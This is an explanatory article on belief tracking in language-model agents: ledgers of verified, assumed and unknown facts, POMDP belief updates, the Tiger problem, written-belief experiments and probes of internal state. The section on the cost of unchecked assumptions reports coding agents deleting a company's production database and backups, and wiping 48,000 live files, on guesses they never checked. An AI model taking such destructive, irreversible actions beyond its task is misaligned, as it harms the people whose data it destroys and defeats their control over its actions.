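# Tracking known, assumed and unknown facts in language-model agents

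## Background: agents that act on facts they have not checked

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as a shell command or a database query, reading the result, and choosing again until it finishes the task. It rarely sees all of the file system, website or company database it works on, so it fills the gaps with assumptions, many of which are never checked. Belief-tracking methods keep a separate record of what an agent has checked, what it assumes and what it does not know.

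A false assumption that leads a chatbot to write a wrong sentence may lead an agent to delete a directory. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of such errors by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), explains that an agent's mistakes can arise at one step, while the agent reads a result or makes a plan, and then accumulate through the steps that follow.

### The loop and its transcript

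Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the scaffold (Bolin calls it the "harness"), assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, the Unix command that lists a directory's contents. The scaffold runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

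At the start, the agent has little information about the machine. Codex's opening prompt contains the current working directory, the type of shell, a description of the agent's permissions and any instructions the user has written in advance. The agent has to get any other information about the machine through tool calls, and the results are added to the transcript, the running text of instructions, actions and results. Codex resends the transcript with every query, so the model's only information about the task so far is what the transcript contains.

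The length of a transcript is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take in and produce in one query. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, and several current models, including Claude Fable 5.1, accept a million. Quality declines before the transcript reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the window fills.

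Scaffolds deal with the limit by compaction, which replaces the transcript with something shorter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex now compacts automatically, and its shortened transcript includes an encrypted item that users cannot read. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter later.

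### Hidden state

An environment has a state, meaning everything that is true of it at a given moment, and the agent receives observations of that state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulating environments for agents, writes one step of the process as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent receives only the observation. In the paper's example, deleting a file can change the state without producing any informative output. The hidden state consists of the facts the agent has not observed that affect what its actions do.

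How much of the environment stays hidden from an agent depends on the channel through which it observes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what environments return to an agent, tabulates these channels for seven kinds of task. A web agent receives the browser's state and an accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page's elements. A phone agent receives the hierarchy of items on the screen and the state of the app. Neither sees the stock table behind a shop's web page. In a simulated home, an agent can't see a cup in a closed cupboard until it opens the door. An agent also can't be sure that its own actions worked. Lin and colleagues describe a smart-home command to turn off the lights that works 90 percent of the time and otherwise changes nothing because of a slow network or a system error.

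Some tests hide facts from the agent. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a text file specifies an environment, including constraints that the user never mentions, and a second language model uses the file to simulate that environment while the agent works in it. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) puts an agent into a fresh copy of DiscoveryWorld, a simulated setting for scientific tasks, and has it verify, revise or reject a guess about an unstated rule by acting there. The agent sees no score and must judge the guess from what the environment returns.

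Loading more facts into the prompt beforehand helps only to a point. User environments are open-ended, as *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, and it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter to later actions. The standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent keeps a probability for every state the world might be in. Language-model agents mostly store their information about the world as sentences instead.

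### Verified facts, assumptions and unknowns

In a fictional example, a server's disk is nearly full, and a user tells an agent to free some space. The agent lists a directory named `exports_old`, finds 1,140 files totaling 212 gigabytes, sees that the newest is eleven months old, and plans to delete them all.

A *verified fact* is a statement for which the agent can point to a supporting observation. The agent has verified that the directory holds those files, because it can consult the output of the listing. The listing contains names, sizes and dates, so it does not establish who uses the files. A plain `ls` also omits files whose names begin with a dot.

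An *assumption* is a statement the agent relies on without an observation that supports it. The plan to delete the directory relies on the assumption that nothing still reads from it. The directory's name suggests this, but the files' modification dates do not help, since a nightly job could read a file for years without changing its date.

An *unknown* is a question that bears on the task and that the agent records as unanswered, such as whether a backup exists in this example. The agent has no evidence about the backup or the readers, but its plan to delete the directory relies on an assumption about the readers and leaves the backup question open. If the agent deletes the directory without ever asking whether a backup exists, the unnoticed gap does not count as an unknown, because the agent never recorded the question.

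### Closed and open worlds

The agent probably wrote in its plan that nothing reads from the directory because it had come across no program that does. In database theory, the rule that would justify this step is called the *closed-world assumption*. Reiter (1977) defined it in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a workshop paper published in 1978. Under this rule, if the database gives no proof that a basic fact is true, the fact counts as false. For example, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects, so if it has no entry for a flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, then flight 103 does not connect them.

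Under the *open-world* reading, a missing record means "not known". Reiter illustrated the contrast with a database of four teachers and three students, in which four entries pair a teacher with a student. Teachers a and b have entries for student B, so on the closed reading c and d do not teach B. On the open reading the database cannot settle who does not teach B, because a missing entry does not show that the pairing is false. To get c and d, someone would have to record the negative facts as well, and there are eight even in this small example. In larger databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, which is why the closed reading is convenient. However, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", as Reiter put it.

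The closed reading also removes a kind of answer that an agent often needs. Reiter's open-world databases can return "either this or that": if everyone lives in one of two cities and the records do not settle which one a certain person lives in, the answer names both. He proved that under the closed-world assumption such indefinite answers cannot arise. Worse, the assumption can turn a sound record into a contradiction. Suppose a note beside the export directory reads "backup is on server 1 or server 2". Nothing proves that the backup is on server 1, so the closed reading denies it, and denies server 2 for the same reason, and the two denials together contradict the note. (Reiter showed that the trouble cannot occur in a consistent database whose statements never offer alternatives of this sort.)

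Closed reasoning is sound wherever the source is complete. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, starts from the observation that a data source often has full knowledge of only part of its domain. For example, if a file is missing from a full directory listing that includes hidden files, we can conclude that it is not in that directory, but the listing gives us no grounds for conclusions about programs elsewhere on the network. If the company kept an exhaustive register of every job that touches the disk, the absence of `exports_old` from it would be good evidence that no job uses it, but the agent's own transcript is not such a register. A language model does not explicitly apply Reiter's rule, but it often behaves as if it did.

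### What a transcript blurs and a ledger separates

In the transcript of the fictional case, the output of the listing comes first. A little further down, while planning, the model writes that these exports are no longer in use. Both are now text in the same document, and the model reads both at every later step. Tone does not help to tell them apart. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on agent security, Dykstra (2026) observes that people mark the limits of what they know by hedging or admitting ignorance, whereas current AI systems write in a nearly constant register whether or not their claims have a sound basis.

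Compaction makes matters worse. A summary might reduce the whole episode to "exports_old: 212 GB of unused exports, can be deleted", which mixes an observed size with a guess that the exports are unused. The listing itself may be gone. Anthropic counts clearing old tool results among the safest forms of compaction, since an agent seldom needs the raw output again. That is reasonable for continuing the task, but it also removes the evidence for what the agent had verified. The summary would not mention the backup either, because nothing about it was ever written down.

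A ledger is a written, structured record of facts that the scaffold keeps apart from the transcript. In its simplest form it has three columns:

| Verified | Assumed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `exports_old` holds 1,140 files, 212 GB (listing, step 4) | Nothing still reads from `exports_old` | Does a backup of these files exist? |

A careful reader could have worked out every fact in the table from the full transcript. The table labels the guess as a guess and gives the scaffold, the user or the model a place to find the backup question before the deletion runs. This depends on the agent putting each entry in the right column. If it enters "nothing reads from this directory" in the left-hand column, the guess looks better established than it did in the transcript.

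### What unchecked assumptions cost

Real deletions have followed much the same course. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of the small software company PocketOS with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the live system, and deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle. When the company's founder asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasons may not match the process that produced the action, but the sequence of events does not depend on that account.

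In September a developer described how an AI coding agent had deleted files from a live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. The developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. A list of known, assumed and unknown facts would not include whether those folders were ordinary ones until someone thought to ask.

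*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined coding agents that continue to the next request without anyone verifying the existing code. After a single unverified mistake, the rate at which agents failed the next request's tests rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Some of the rise reflects harder requests, but on the same requests, agents failed 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the human developers' code at the same point. Each further unverified mistake in the existing code roughly doubled the odds of failure. Stronger models did better on verified code, but unverified code raised failure rates by a similar amount for all of them, and the tests that agents wrote barely lowered the chance of a miss. The failures did not all come from false beliefs about hidden state. For all models but one, the most common cause was that the agent broke behaviour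 the request had not touched.

Handling the export directory well would take several steps, each relying on the ones before it. The agent has to represent its beliefs in a way that lets it consider both "nothing reads these files" and "a nightly job reads these files" as possibilities. It has to record those beliefs where compaction will not remove them, and grade them, because a guess from a directory's name deserves less trust than a guess from a search of the job scheduler. It has to keep the record current, since a colleague may copy new files into `exports_old` an hour after the listing. Before it deletes anything, it has to identify which beliefs the deletion depends on. Then it has to decide whether to check them, which is easier when checking means a ten-second search for readers than when it means messaging an administrator who may not answer until Monday.

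## Belief distributions and the single guess of a language-model agent

In the example of the agent with the nearly full disk, either nothing reads the files in `exports_old` or a nightly job does. An agent that uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) gives each possibility a probability and revises them after every step. A language-model agent usually writes down one of the two possibilities and continues.

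### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot rely on its wheels or its sensors. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A POMDP describes this kind of situation with six parts, which the disk case can illustrate:

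- $S$ is the set of states the world may be in. If the only open question is whether a job reads the files, there are two.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as searching the job scheduler or deleting the directory.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition function, is the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A search leaves the world as it was, and a deletion does not.
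- $R(s, a)$, the reward, is a number for how good or bad it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. Deleting unused files earns a little, and deleting files that a job needs costs a great deal.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations the agent can receive, such as "the search found a job" and "the search found nothing".
- $O(o \mid s', a)$, the observation function, is the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A job on another server might escape the search, so "found nothing" has some probability even when a job exists.

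The previous section's distribution over next states and observations, $P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, is the product of $T$ and $O$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward.

The model has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Searching the scheduler is an ordinary action whose benefit comes through $O$. Even a mistake can be informative, since hitting a wall shows that the robot was in a dead end.

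### Updating a belief

A belief state $b$ gives every state $s$ a probability $b(s)$, and these probabilities add up to one. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, it works out its new belief $b'$ in two steps, which together make up the Bayes filter. The first step predicts what the action has done to the world, before the agent takes the observation into account:

$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_{s \in S} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

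For each state $s'$ that the world could be in now, the sum goes through every state $s$ that it could have been in before, and adds up the chances of having been in $s$ and moved to $s'$. The second step corrects the prediction in the light of the observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{s'' \in S} O(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar{b}(s'')}$$

The numerator multiplies the predicted probability of $s'$ by the probability of seeing $o$ in $s'$, which gives more weight to states that make $o$ likely. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

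Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The action "east" moves the agent one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and the agent stays put if the row ends in that direction. It starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. After one move east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero, and dividing the others by their total gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent can now be fairly confident that it is in square 4, although the squares it has seen look identical.

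*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a paper on attaching such a filter to a language model, acknowledges that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step. Omitting this step gives a wrong belief whenever an action can change the state.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. An agent that computes it correctly can throw away everything older and lose nothing. Since the past affects the future only through the present state, the probability of any future course of events, for a given plan of action, is an average over the possible present states:

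$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{s \in S} P(\text{future} \mid s)\, b(s)$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $b$. If two histories lead to the same belief, the agent's prospects are the same after both, whatever it does next, so it has no reason to act differently. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The earliest of several sources that Kaelbling and colleagues cite for the result is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

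The result turns a problem with a hidden state into one with a visible state, because the agent always has access to its own belief. In the new problem, the reward for an action is the average of $R(s, a)$ over the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this is the reward the agent can really expect, because the belief comes from a correct model. They acknowledge that the agent may appear to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. Their argument depends on $T$ and $O$ being right.

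They also considered using the most probable state as the belief, but rejected it because it leaves out how unsure the agent is. Their robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Recording only "fourth floor" would leave out the other possibility, and the robot might do better to look for a sign on the wall.

### The Tiger problem

The paper's main example, the Tiger problem, quantifies what the most probable state leaves out. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors, and a reward of 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, at a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again.

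At the start the belief is 0.5 for each door. Opening one is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average, so paying 1 to listen is much better. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the correction gives

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

The better door is now the one on the right, but opening it has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.97$, and the expected value of opening the right-hand door is about $+6.7$. If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the expected value is zero when $10p = 100(1 - p)$, or $p \approx 0.91$.

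| Heard so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door | Most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | −45 | neither |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 | left |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 | neither |
| left, right, left | 0.85 | −6.5 | left |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | left |
| left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 | left |

An agent that keeps only the sentence "the tiger is on the left" has the same record after one reading as after two that agree, so it acts the same way in both cases. If its rule is to open the other door, it loses 6.5 on average whenever it has heard the tiger only once. If its rule is to listen again, it keeps taking readings, with a penalty for each, after it has enough of them. In the disk case, the note "nothing reads `exports_old`" could come from a guess based on the directory's name or from a thorough search of every scheduler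 in the company.

Some earlier planning programs marked each fact as true, false or unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues objected that this leaves no room for degrees of belief. Someone who is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may well try it before looking it up. With only three values, a program would have to mark beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 both as "unknown" or both as "true", unless its designer happened to put the boundary between them.

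But the agent does not always need the probabilities themselves. When Kaelbling and colleagues solved the Tiger problem for a long run of decisions, the best policy was to keep listening until the agent had heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. An agent can follow this rule by keeping a running count of lefts minus rights. If its hearing is only 65 percent accurate, it needs a lead of five. The agent's record can be far smaller than a belief distribution, as long as it separates the situations that call for different actions. For some problems, however, no fixed number of memory states is enough.

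### What the exact method demands

To run the filter, someone has to list every state and supply the probabilities in $T$ and $O$. In the Tiger problem that takes a few lines. But twenty yes-or-no facts about an office server already make 1,048,576 possible states, and $T$ must include a probability for every pair of them under every action. Designers can specify far fewer probabilities where facts are independent of one another. They still have to specify how likely a search of the scheduler is to miss a job, and usually nobody has measured that.

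Choosing the best action is much harder than updating the belief. A complete plan is a tree that names a first action, then a second action for each observation that might follow, and so on. The Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a four-step plan has 15 actions to choose, which allows 14,348,907 different plans. Algorithms can discard most of them early, but as plans get longer, the number soon becomes too large even so. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, while an approximate method gave a very good solution to a robot-navigation problem with 89 states.

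Faster computers do not remove the obstacle. As Chattopadhayay and Halder note, exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Over an unlimited number of steps it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Approximate planners can handle problems of useful size, for example by simulating many random continuations from the current belief, but they also need the probabilities or a simulator that reproduces them. These results limit planning, but an agent can still keep an accurate belief and choose its actions from it by a cruder method.

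Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *PABU* that language-model agents ordinarily work from their full history because nobody knows the dynamics of the environments they act in or the ideal way to turn a history into a belief. They replace the history with a record of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions the agent has already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. Models trained to use this record completed 81.0 percent of tasks across eight simulated environments, 23.9 percent better than the best earlier models that used the full history, and needed 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. Jiang and colleagues call the record a belief state but say that it contains no probabilities over hidden states. Much of the recent literature on agents uses the term in this looser sense.

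### Acting on the text of a history

A language-model agent chooses its next action based on the text of its transcript. By Chattopadhayay and Halder's definition, it acts on its belief only if it chooses actions with the same probabilities after any two histories that justify the same belief. In the Tiger problem, for example, it would have to treat the histories "left" and "left, right, left" alike.

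Nothing in the agent's loop ensures this. The two histories produce different strings, and a model's output generally changes with the string it receives. The output may also change with the formatting, the order of events, or the reasoning the model wrote along the way, none of which need affect the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that a language-model agent generally fails the condition, and infer that an external program should do the filtering. Their argument proves that there is no guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how far the actions diverge. The next section covers their experiments with the Tiger problem.

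A good reply to the argument is that an agent loses no information if it reads its full history, provided it can work out the belief again each time, because the history contains everything that went into the belief. Reasoning models try to do this. DeepSeek R1, playing Wordle with its whole history in view, began a turn by reviewing the feedback on each earlier guess and listing the letters that had to be in the secret word. But the model has to repeat the inference at every step, and could make a new error each time.

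The reply no longer holds once a summary replaces the history. The summary "The tiger is probably on the left" omits how many readings support it, and the agent cannot later recover that number by reasoning. A summary that describes the exports as unused omits the possibility that a nightly job uses them.

### Beliefs written in sentences

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested what happens when an agent has to work from a written belief alone. Their scaffold calls the model twice at each step. The first call gives the model the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the environment's response, and asks for an updated belief in ordinary language. The second gives it the instructions and the new belief, and asks for an action. The belief update takes the same inputs as the Bayes filter, but sentences replace the probabilities and the model's own reasoning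 replaces the two equations.

The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 instances of each of five tasks. In Wordle and Mastermind, the model finds a secret word or a four-digit code from feedback on its guesses. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it narrows down a topic or a city by asking questions. In Customer Service, it diagnoses a fault by giving a simulated customer instructions. For comparison, the models also did the tasks with their full history, and with both the history and the written beliefs.

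Replacing the history with the agent's written beliefs often reduced the success rate, by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the loss was large, agents with both the beliefs and the history generally did better than agents with the beliefs alone. This suggests that the loss came from what the beliefs omitted or got wrong, and that writing them did no harm in itself. Errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each update takes careful reasoning. Sometimes the model reasoned badly, for example by assuming that a code could not repeat a digit, and sometimes it recalled an event that had never happened.

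A single bad update can do lasting damage, as it did in one Mastermind game where the secret code was 4518. DeepSeek R1's written belief listed twelve possible codes, all beginning with 45, and the secret was among them. The model guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct and in the right place, and that the fourth was not in the code. Three of the twelve candidates fit that answer: 4518, 4527 and 4537. While updating, however, the model recalled feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made, concluded that the 7 had to be in last place, and wrote down only 4527 and 4537, eliminating the true code. An agent with the full history could have looked up its earlier guesses. In a Bayes filter, a state with zero probability stays at zero as long as the world does not change, because each correction multiplies that probability by the likelihood of the new evidence. A language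 model can notice a contradiction later and start again. Lidayan and colleagues saw models do so, but by then they had often wasted too many turns.

A game of Twenty Questions went wrong in a different way. The answer was "waistcoat", but after fifteen questions DeepSeek R1's belief described a strapless bridal top and offered three varieties of it. The belief contained several possibilities, as it should, but they were all versions of the same mistake. In its own game with the same answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a numbered list of fifteen facts, including that the garment had short sleeves, and ended up with a short-sleeved shirt to go with a tuxedo. Another language model answered the questions in these games, and its answers may be partly to blame. An agent can't discount facts from an unreliable source unless its written belief records where each fact came from.

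By the twentieth step, the written beliefs were on average 21 percent as long as the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27 percent for R1 and 52 percent for Gemini, which tended to copy out every answer in full. In the tasks where its success rate held up, R1 also used 24 percent fewer reasoning tokens per step in total, because it no longer worked out the state of the game again before each move.

Training narrowed the gap in performance. Lidayan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three-character codes. Training rewarded the model when its written belief matched the characters still possible at each position, which a program can compute exactly from the game's history. This model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game. A model with the full history, trained only on the results of its games, averaged 9.7, and a model that used written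 beliefs but received no reward for their accuracy averaged 10.8.

In a coding task where no program could compute the correct belief, the reward instead measured how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from what it had written. The code passed 47.9 percent of the tests, compared with 45.5 percent without the extra reward and 51.9 percent for the model with the full history. Beliefs improved most where something outside the model could check them exactly. The frontier models in the first experiment are well over a year old, and the strongest of the three lost the least, so current ones may update their beliefs more reliably. None of the tasks ran for more than 20 steps, while a coding agent may take hundreds.

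### When beliefs drift from the truth

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, asked why agents that have to gather information by asking questions so often end up repeating themselves. They compared an ideal reasoner, which updates by Bayes' rule, with a language model, which updates by some imperfect rule of its own. They measured how far a belief $b$ is from the truth by

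$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

where $s^*$ is the true state. The measure is zero when the agent is certain of the truth, and it grows as the truth loses probability. If the tiger really is on the left, a belief of 0.85 for the left door scores 0.16. An agent that has misheard the tiger on the right twice gives the left door only 0.03, and scores 3.5.

The main theorem of Zou and colleagues assumes that the model's update errors grow at least in proportion to $\Psi$ once $\Psi$ is large. Under that and some milder conditions, there is a threshold beyond which the agent makes no further progress on average, however many questions it asks. They call the beliefs beyond the threshold a belief trap region. They tested the assumption on one task with two sizes of Qwen-2.5, and the errors grew with the distance from the truth in both.

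The theorem has a practical consequence for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, spreads the credit or blame for a result over all the steps that led to it. If an attempt ends with many useless questions, the good questions before them can therefore be blamed too. Zou and colleagues ended a training attempt when the set of possible answers had not shrunk for several steps, or when a simple sign, such as a repeated question, suggested that it had stopped shrinking. Across five tasks, this raised performance by up to 30 points and reduced token use by up to 34 percent.

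The gains show that the wasted steps harmed training, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs. A trainer could cut off repetitive attempts without any theory of why models repeat themselves, and the theorem's central assumption already includes errors that lead to more errors. Zou and colleagues could not observe the agent's belief, which is the quantity their theory is about. They write that it is only implicit in the agent's reasoning and activations, and that recovering it precisely is not feasible in practice.

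### Evidence that models track state internally

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, could encode a belief that never appears in its output. To look for one, researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict a quantity such as the probability of a hidden state from the activations alone. Several of these experiments are evidence against the view that a language model holds only a single guess.

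Most of them use hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without the actions. A hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step, and the best prediction of the next symbol requires the Bayes filter. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) showed that small networks trained on such sequences represent the belief states in their activations, generally spread across several layers. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a network with 2.68 million parameters trained on sequences of 20 steps stayed close to the exact answer on sequences of 50 steps.

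Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same in ordinary language models not trained for the task. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed so that the language models were unlikely to have encountered them before. Simple linear probes recovered the true belief states well, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). The probes failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones.

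They then changed the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Inserting the correct belief kept the model's predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. The models were therefore using the information, but not all of it, because a probe-like readout from the middle layers usually predicted the next symbol better than the model's own output did.

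Other experiments tested how models keep track of a state that they could in principle know exactly. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Layer by layer, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones instead of following them one at a time, so each additional layer could cover a sequence about twice as long. As a shortcut, some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out some of the possible orders. This second method often failed on long sequences, and chance largely determined which method a model learned. Two models that give the same answers on short tasks may therefore differ on long ones.

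Poker has both visible and hidden cards. For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated hands. A probe of the model identified the rank of a player's hand, which depends only on cards the player can see, with about 98 percent accuracy. But the player's chance of winning also depends on the opponents' hidden cards, and the probe's predictions of that chance had a correlation of only 0.59 with the correct values. The study used one small model and simulated games, and Kamel and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to other settings.

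These experiments rule out the strong claim that language models have no belief distributions. The clearest results come from settings in which a few fixed rules produce thousands of symbols. In the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, predictions kept improving for the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols while the model was still working out the rules. An agent on an unfamiliar server, by contrast, gets a few dozen observations of very different kinds.

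### Why a scaffold cannot check an internal belief

A model may act against its internal belief even when that belief is good. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The model could see the whole maze at every move, so it had no hidden facts to guess. The researchers estimated its beliefs with probes and its preferences from its moves. They then calculated the belief-action gap, which is how much value each move gave up compared with the best move under those beliefs. In the Tiger problem, an agent with one decision left that is 85% sure which door hides the tiger has a gap of 5.5 if it opens the other door, since opening is worth −6.5 and listening −1.

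Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. Reasoning made the moves fit the beliefs better, although the probes decoded the model's position less accurately afterwards. The sizes of the gaps are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45 percent of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Three individual cases are easier to interpret, because the model had chosen to walk into a wall but, when asked directly, correctly answered that the direction was blocked.

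In the same study, Okcu and colleagues compared ways of changing the model's choices. When they forced the model to choose after a passage of reasoning taken from a different decision, its choice followed that passage. Editing the activations from which probes could accurately read the state had much less effect. This result gives people building scaffolds a practical reason to put beliefs into words.

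Most scaffolds could not use the activations anyway. A scaffold around a commercial model receives only text and requests for tool calls. A scaffold running on the same machine as an open model can read the activations, but it needs a probe to interpret them, and training a probe requires the correct answers. Balcells and colleagues fitted a new probe for each sequence, using 1,000 positions at which they had computed the true belief from the rules that generated the symbols. Nobody has such rules for a company's file server, and a scaffold that had them could run the Bayes filter itself without a probe.

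A probe that finds no belief states is also inconclusive. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* mentions a network with hand-chosen weights that solves one of these prediction problems perfectly, although no linear probe can read the belief states from it. A successful probe might show that the model gives a nightly job a probability of 0.1, but not what evidence that estimate rests on, which a reviewer needs to know when deciding whether to allow the deletion.

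The internal belief also lasts only as long as the text it is based on stays in the prompt, because a model computes its activations from the prompt. After compaction, the model has to form its belief from the summary.

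## Calculating the belief outside the language model

Most scaffolds cannot read a model's internal belief. When Lidayan and colleagues had models write their beliefs in sentences, an error in one update often carried over into the next. A scaffold can avoid both problems by using ordinary code to keep a probability for every possible state of the world and revise these probabilities after each observation. The language model then reads the probabilities and chooses an action.

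A short program can apply the Bayes filter for hundreds of steps without error and log every probability at each step, so an operator can inspect the belief behind each action. A language model can interpret a request such as "find me something to drink from" and relate it to the available actions.

### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is a Python program of under 400 lines that runs between the environment and the model. The Tiger problem, in which the agent correctly hears which door the tiger is behind 85 percent of the time, shows how one step works.

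The step begins with the filter, which holds the old belief, say 0.5 for each door, and tables of the transition and observation probabilities. When the environment reports a sound on the left, the filter predicts and corrects the belief, and the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85. If an observation is impossible according to the tables, the filter would have to divide by zero, so the program flags the event for an operator because the tables don't match the environment.

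A second function turns the belief into text. In the Tiger test it writes one line for each state, with the probability to four decimal places, so the model reads 0.8500 for the left and 0.1500 for the right. When there are many states, the function can list the most probable ones and give the combined probability of the rest.

The model then receives a prompt with these numbers and a fixed header that gives the goal, the rewards and the names of the actions. The prompt contains no earlier actions, observations or reasoning, and the scaffold starts a new conversation at every step. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore produce the same prompt, so any difference in how the model responds to them is due to chance. The prompt also does not grow with the number of steps.

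Finally, a parser searches the reply for a line that begins with the word "ACTION" and contains exactly one of the permitted names. If it finds none, the scaffold prompts the model once more. If that also fails, the scaffold uses a default action, which in the Tiger problem is to listen. The filter takes the action and the next observation, and the cycle repeats.

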